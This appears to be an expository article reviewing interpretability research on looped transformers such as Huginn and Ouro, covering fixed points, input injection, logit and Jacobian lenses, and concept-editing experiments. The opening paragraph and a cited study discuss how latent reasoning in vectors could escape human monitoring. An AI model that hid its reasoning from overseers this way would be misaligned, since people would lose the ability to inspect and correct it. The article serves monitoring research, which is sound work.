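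Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text, which people can read, although the text doesn't always reflect the underlying computation. A looped model can do some of this work in its vectors instead. Geiping and colleagues hope that these vectors will capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that if reasoning moves from text into vectors, people would lose both control over it and the ability to interpret it. Monitoring such a model requires reading its vectors, which is much easier if each concept keeps the same direction.

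### Between layers and between loops

Each token in a transformer has its own residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Without normalisation, layer $\ell$ computes

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$$

so the stream after three layers is $x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1) + F_2(x_2)$. Unlike the feedforward networks that Balduzzi and Ghifary considered, transformers therefore add one layer's output to the next layer's, and the type rules would count against even an ordinary transformer unless all its layers write in the same type.

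In a looped model, a feature's direction can change between the layers of a loop, or at the same layer from one loop to the next. Suppose the looped block has two layers. The first rotates the plane that contains the "plural" feature by 90 degrees, and the second rotates it back. A researcher then needs two directions to read the feature, one for each layer, and both work in every loop. If the second layer doesn't rotate the plane back, each loop turns it by another 90 degrees, so the right direction also depends on the loop. Changes between layers are only a nuisance, since a researcher always knows which layer a state came from. Changes between loops are closer to what Balduzzi and Ghifary objected to, because the same weights then receive the same feature along different directions.

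### Two decodings of one state

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn 100 questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and prompted it to answer straight away. They ran 16 loops and decoded the state after every layer with both a logit lens and a coda lens. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the intermediate state, while the coda lens first passes that state through the two closing layers. Each lens ranks the vocabulary, and Lu and colleagues counted how many of the top five tokens could begin a number.

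| Layer of the core | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | Many numbers, such as "5" and "3" | Almost none, but words such as "answer" and "clarification" |
| Fourth | Almost none, but words such as "unity" and "friendships" | Nearly 100% numbers, such as "6" and "5" |

The pattern repeated with every loop, which points to a change between layers rather than between loops. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output looks different because it feeds both the next loop and the coda. A simpler explanation for the coda lens results is that the coda received only the fourth layer's output in training, so nothing trained it to work on other inputs.

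The logit lens results on arithmetic may not hold for other text. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) decoded Huginn's states directly while it answered eight chat prompts. The top token matched the one Huginn went on to produce at 15 to 25% of positions, with little variation across the core. That token's probability was highest after the last layer of each loop, where the logit lens failed on arithmetic.

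Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results. If Huginn computes 2 * 3 + 1 in steps, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7 does. In 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer ranked higher from the start. The order reversed for most questions at around the sixth loop, which the researchers don't explain. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in the loops, but note that their tools might have missed it. Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also suggests that the loops do little such reasoning. Accuracy rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32 when Huginn had to answer directly, but reached 24.9% when it could write out its steps.

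### Each layer settles to its own point

Blayney and colleagues asked what happens to the state as the loops continue. Suppose a block has three layers, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$, and the whole block leaves some state $X$ unchanged:

$$B_3(B_2(B_1(X))) = X$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides and writing $Y = B_1(X)$ gives $B_1(B_3(B_2(Y))) = Y$, so a full cycle that starts at the second layer leaves $Y$ unchanged. The same argument works for every layer. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and the state repeats the cycle $X$, $B_1(X)$, $B_2(B_1(X))$, $X$.

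To see whether trained models behave this way, Blayney and colleagues ran four of them for 128 loops on 256 maths problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its value in the last loop. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that earlier researchers had converted into a looped model settled quickly, but the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro kept drifting. Geiping and colleagues had seen some of Huginn's states circle indefinitely, for example at the token "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, but Blayney and colleagues found that only about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle. A long system prompt raised this to 0.14%.

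Once the states have settled, they barely change from loop to loop, so a probe fitted to the second layer in loop 60 has to give nearly the same output in loop 70. This reasoning applies less to the early loops, where the state is still changing. Convergence alone also doesn't show that "plural" lies along the same direction in different texts, because each text has its own fixed point.

The model's work does change from layer to layer. In most of the models, each loop repeats roughly the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once, from gathering information across tokens to refining the prediction. Ouro has no coda to handle the last stage, so its later loops begin by moving the state back out of a form that the output layer can read. The logit lens therefore becomes less accurate and then more accurate again within each of these loops.

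A wider comparison suggests that Ouro models don't all drift to the same degree. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) studied eight looped models from four families. They counted a token as settled if the last changes to its state were less than a quarter as large as the first ones. By this measure, 98 to 100% of tokens settled in the three models with input injection and 93 to 96% in the larger Ouro, but only 10 to 19% in the smaller one.

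Settling in this sense is weaker than reaching a fixed point. The researchers ran Ouro for six loops, giving five steps between states, and compared the last step with the first. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 would count as settling, yet a state that keeps moving in steps that shrink at this rate can travel any distance. Blayney and colleagues also found that the steps of the smaller Ouro model kept shrinking, although it never reached a fixed point.

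Olszowiec and colleagues also checked whether attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from other tokens, change roles in later loops. They described the attention pattern of each head in the block's last layer with eight statistics, then divided the change in these statistics across loops by the typical difference between two heads. The ratio is 0 if a head's role stays fixed and 1 if the head changes as much as heads differ from one another. It ranged from 0.02 in a converted OLMo model to 0.44 in the smaller Ouro model. Nearly half of the change in that Ouro model was a shift shared by all its heads, and without it the ratio was 0.24. Researchers who work out what a head does in one loop can therefore expect it to do much the same in the next.

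### What re-injecting the text does

Blayney and colleagues explain the part played by input injection with a linear approximation that they take from the work on Parcae:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B e$$

If the state starts at zero, then after $k$ loops it is $(I + A + A^2 + \dots + A^{k-1})\,Be$. This is the unrolled sum of a classical recurrent network, except that every power of $A$ multiplies the same input. If every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1, the sum approaches a fixed vector, even if $A$ rotates the state.

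For example, let $A$ turn the plane by 90 degrees and halve its length, and let $Be$ be (1, 0), which stands for "plural".

| Loop | What remains of the first loop's contribution | Whole state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 3 | (−0.25, 0) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0, −0.125) | (0.75, 0.375) |
| 5 | (0.0625, 0) | (0.8125, 0.375) |

The first contribution keeps turning as it fades, and each loop adds a fresh copy, so the state approaches (0.8, 0.4). After the first few loops, one fixed direction is enough to read "plural". A classical network would settle this way only if it received the same word at every step.

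Without injection, the approximation has $A = I$ and no term $Be$, so nothing pulls the state towards a fixed point. In trained models, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ had a magnitude of 0.48 for the converted Llama and about 0.5 for two similar models. The approximation leaves out the nonlinear part of the block, and it doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro because both normalise the residual stream. Blayney and colleagues therefore also trained small models in which a single number $\rho$ replaced $A$. With $\rho = 0.25$, the model remained stable well beyond the 16 loops used in training, but with $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond that depth. Even with injection, the state failed to settle in untrained networks with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation.

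Huginn depends on the injected text for more than stability. When Wang and Reid scaled the text down to a quarter or less partway through the loops, the predicted next token changed for all eight prompts, even when they weakened the text in only the last four of sixteen loops. When they removed it completely from the ninth loop onward, a concept that had ranked about 11th in the decoded state fell to about 2,700th within one loop, then to chance level. A second experiment is more informative, because these results might only mean that Huginn breaks when its input looks nothing like its training. They replaced the injected text with another prompt that differed in one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the swap came as late as the thirteenth loop, and the old answer faded within about two loops.

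Huginn's state is therefore a poor place to store anything. It looks stable because each loop computes nearly the same content again from the text. The noise tests of Olszowiec and colleagues agree with this. Noise 50 times as large as the starting state barely changed how often the models with injection refused requests or produced broken text. In models without injection, noise four times as large reduced the answers to broken or unrelated text. (In those models the starting state is the prompt itself, so they have no other copy to recover from.)

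### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer already uses the directions of the output layer. The Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues developed for ordinary transformers, estimates how those directions change on the way. It averages over many texts how a small change to an earlier state affects a later one:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{later}}}{\partial h_{\text{earlier}}}\right]$$

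To read an earlier state $h$, a researcher computes $Jh$ and applies the output matrix. If $u$ is the row of output weights for "Italy", the score is $u \cdot (Jh) = (J^{\mathsf{T}}u) \cdot h$, so $J^{\mathsf{T}}u$ is the read direction for "Italy" at the earlier layer. Wang and Reid counted every pass through a layer as a separate layer, which gives 68 layers for Huginn with 16 loops and 192 for the larger Ouro. They then fitted lenses on 1,000 passages of text.

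Wang and Reid compared two lenses in Huginn, one aimed at the end of loop 8 and the other at the end of loop 12. At equal distances from their targets, the lens matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.9991. When they shifted one of them by a loop, the similarity fell to 0.43. The high figure shows that the core does the same thing in every loop, but it doesn't show that features stay fixed. The quarter-turn network would score 1 on the same test, because $V^3$ is the same matrix whenever you start. The lower figure suggests that an extra loop does more than shrink everything equally.

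The lenses' outputs are better evidence that directions stay fixed. Wang and Reid gave Huginn the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". The lens aimed at loop 4 ranked "Tokyo" first in loops 2 and 3, the lens aimed at loop 8 did so in loop 7, and the lens aimed at loop 12 did so in loops 10 and 11. Lenses for different loops are almost interchangeable, so a single set of read directions, one per layer, should detect "Tokyo" in both early and late loops.

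No single lens works more than about two loops before its target. Near the target, a change to the state has much the same effect in every text, so the average effect is informative. Further back, the effects vary between texts and cancel out when averaged. How an old feature changes over time depends on everything else in the state, as it does in a classical recurrent network with a nonlinearity.

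### What happens at the end of an Ouro loop

Wang and Reid gave Ouro the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of the first loop, the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second loop it showed "Italy", which remained in the third and fourth.

They then fitted a linear map from the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third. "Italy" was present at both points, but the map didn't preserve it. In the map's output, its strength was about a tenth of that in the actual third loop, no better than for unrelated words. Distance alone doesn't explain the failure, because a map across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, a transformer without loops, did preserve "Italy", even though by overall measures it matched the later state less well than Ouro's map did. However, this result comes from one riddle and tests an average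 linear map. Ouro doesn't re-read the text, so any information used to recover "Italy" in the third loop must pass from the second in some form.

Wang and Reid attribute the break to Ouro's training, which requires the output layer to predict the next token after every loop. In their account, each loop ends by converting its content into a form suited to that prediction, and the next loop has to convert it back. This fits the dip in logit lens accuracy that Blayney and colleagues found at the start of Ouro's later loops. The training also makes the states at the ends of loops easy to decode. Decoded directly, they gave the next token a probability of 61 to 65%, compared with 2 to 4.5% for states inside Huginn's core.

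The same layer still seems to use similar directions in different loops. At equal distances from the end of a loop, Ouro's lenses had an average similarity of 0.885, rising to 0.988 between the third and fourth loops. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this. Attention stores a key vector and a value vector for each token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Ouro normally stores a separate set of these vectors for each loop, but Zhu and colleagues tried using one set for all four loops while the model wrote its answers.

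| Stored keys and values | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| A set for each loop | 78.92 | 82.40 |
| Last loop only | 78.85 | 80.40 |
| Average of all four | 78.73 | 78.52 |
| First loop only | 18.73 | 8.43 |

A layer in the second loop can evidently use the keys and values that the same layer produced in the fourth. If the loops used unrelated directions, the average of their keys and values would be useless too. The first loop's set may have failed because it encodes information differently, or because the first loop hasn't yet computed what the others need. Sharing keys and values while the model was still reading the prompt also lowered its GSM8K score by more than ten points. In Huginn, where the same matrices produce the keys and values in every loop, Geiping and colleagues reduced the number of stored sets to four with no loss on a conversation benchmark.

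### Editing a concept in the loop

Wang and Reid tested whether the lens directions affect the answers. They replaced one concept in the state with another, such as one country with another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Each condition had 192 trials.

| Model | Where they made the edit | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no loops | Middle layers | 42% |
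| Ouro | Loops 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| Ouro | Loop 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro | Loop 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro | Loop 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn | The last three stretches of layers that its lenses cover | 13% |
| Huginn | The last stretch only | 13% |
| Huginn | The second-to-last stretch only | 3% |

Edits to a single Ouro loop failed for two reasons. After an edit to loop 2, the new answer typically rose to 7th place by the end of that loop, then fell to 44th as later loops restored the original answer. By loop 4, the original answer was already in first place, and an edit there came too late to displace it. In Huginn, early edits faded, and scores were low partly because the model answered only 44% of the questions correctly even without an edit.

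Ouro can't repair every erasure. When the researchers erased one concept's direction in loop 2, Ouro still gave all 42 of its correct answers. When they erased the ten lens directions that best described the state, it gave only 6 of them. Someone who tests a looped model by removing one direction at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't matter.

Researchers also inserted concepts unrelated to the prompt and tested whether the models could report them. Ouro's top answer was the inserted concept in 31% of cases. Huginn and the much larger Qwen model identified none of 97 concepts. Wang and Reid connect this difference to Ouro's training on the output of every loop. That is plausible, but Ouro and Huginn also differ in injection, size and training data, and the study includes only one base model of each kind.

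### How far the comparison with classical networks holds

Recurrent networks and looped transformers both apply the same weights to their own output, but a looped transformer doesn't need its loops to store earlier words, because attention can retrieve them. No new word arrives within a loop to interfere with an older one. The lag, which a classical output layer can't recover from the state, also matters less, because all the content has been through the same number of loops and a researcher can count them.

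Training also favours fixed directions in these models. Huginn's coda has to work after a randomly chosen number of loops, and Ouro's output layer has to work after each of its four loops. The varying delay in Hintze and colleagues' experiments probably had the same effect on vanilla networks. This effect applies to the state at the end of a loop, and the layers within the loop can use other directions.

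Ouro is the most like a classical recurrent network, since it works only from its own state. In practice, an edit made in one loop may not survive the next. The direct test would be to fit a probe at one loop and try it at the same layer in every other loop, like the test Giulianelli and colleagues ran on LSTMs. Blayney and colleagues instead fitted a new probe at every layer of every loop, which locates the information but can't establish whether its direction stayed the same.
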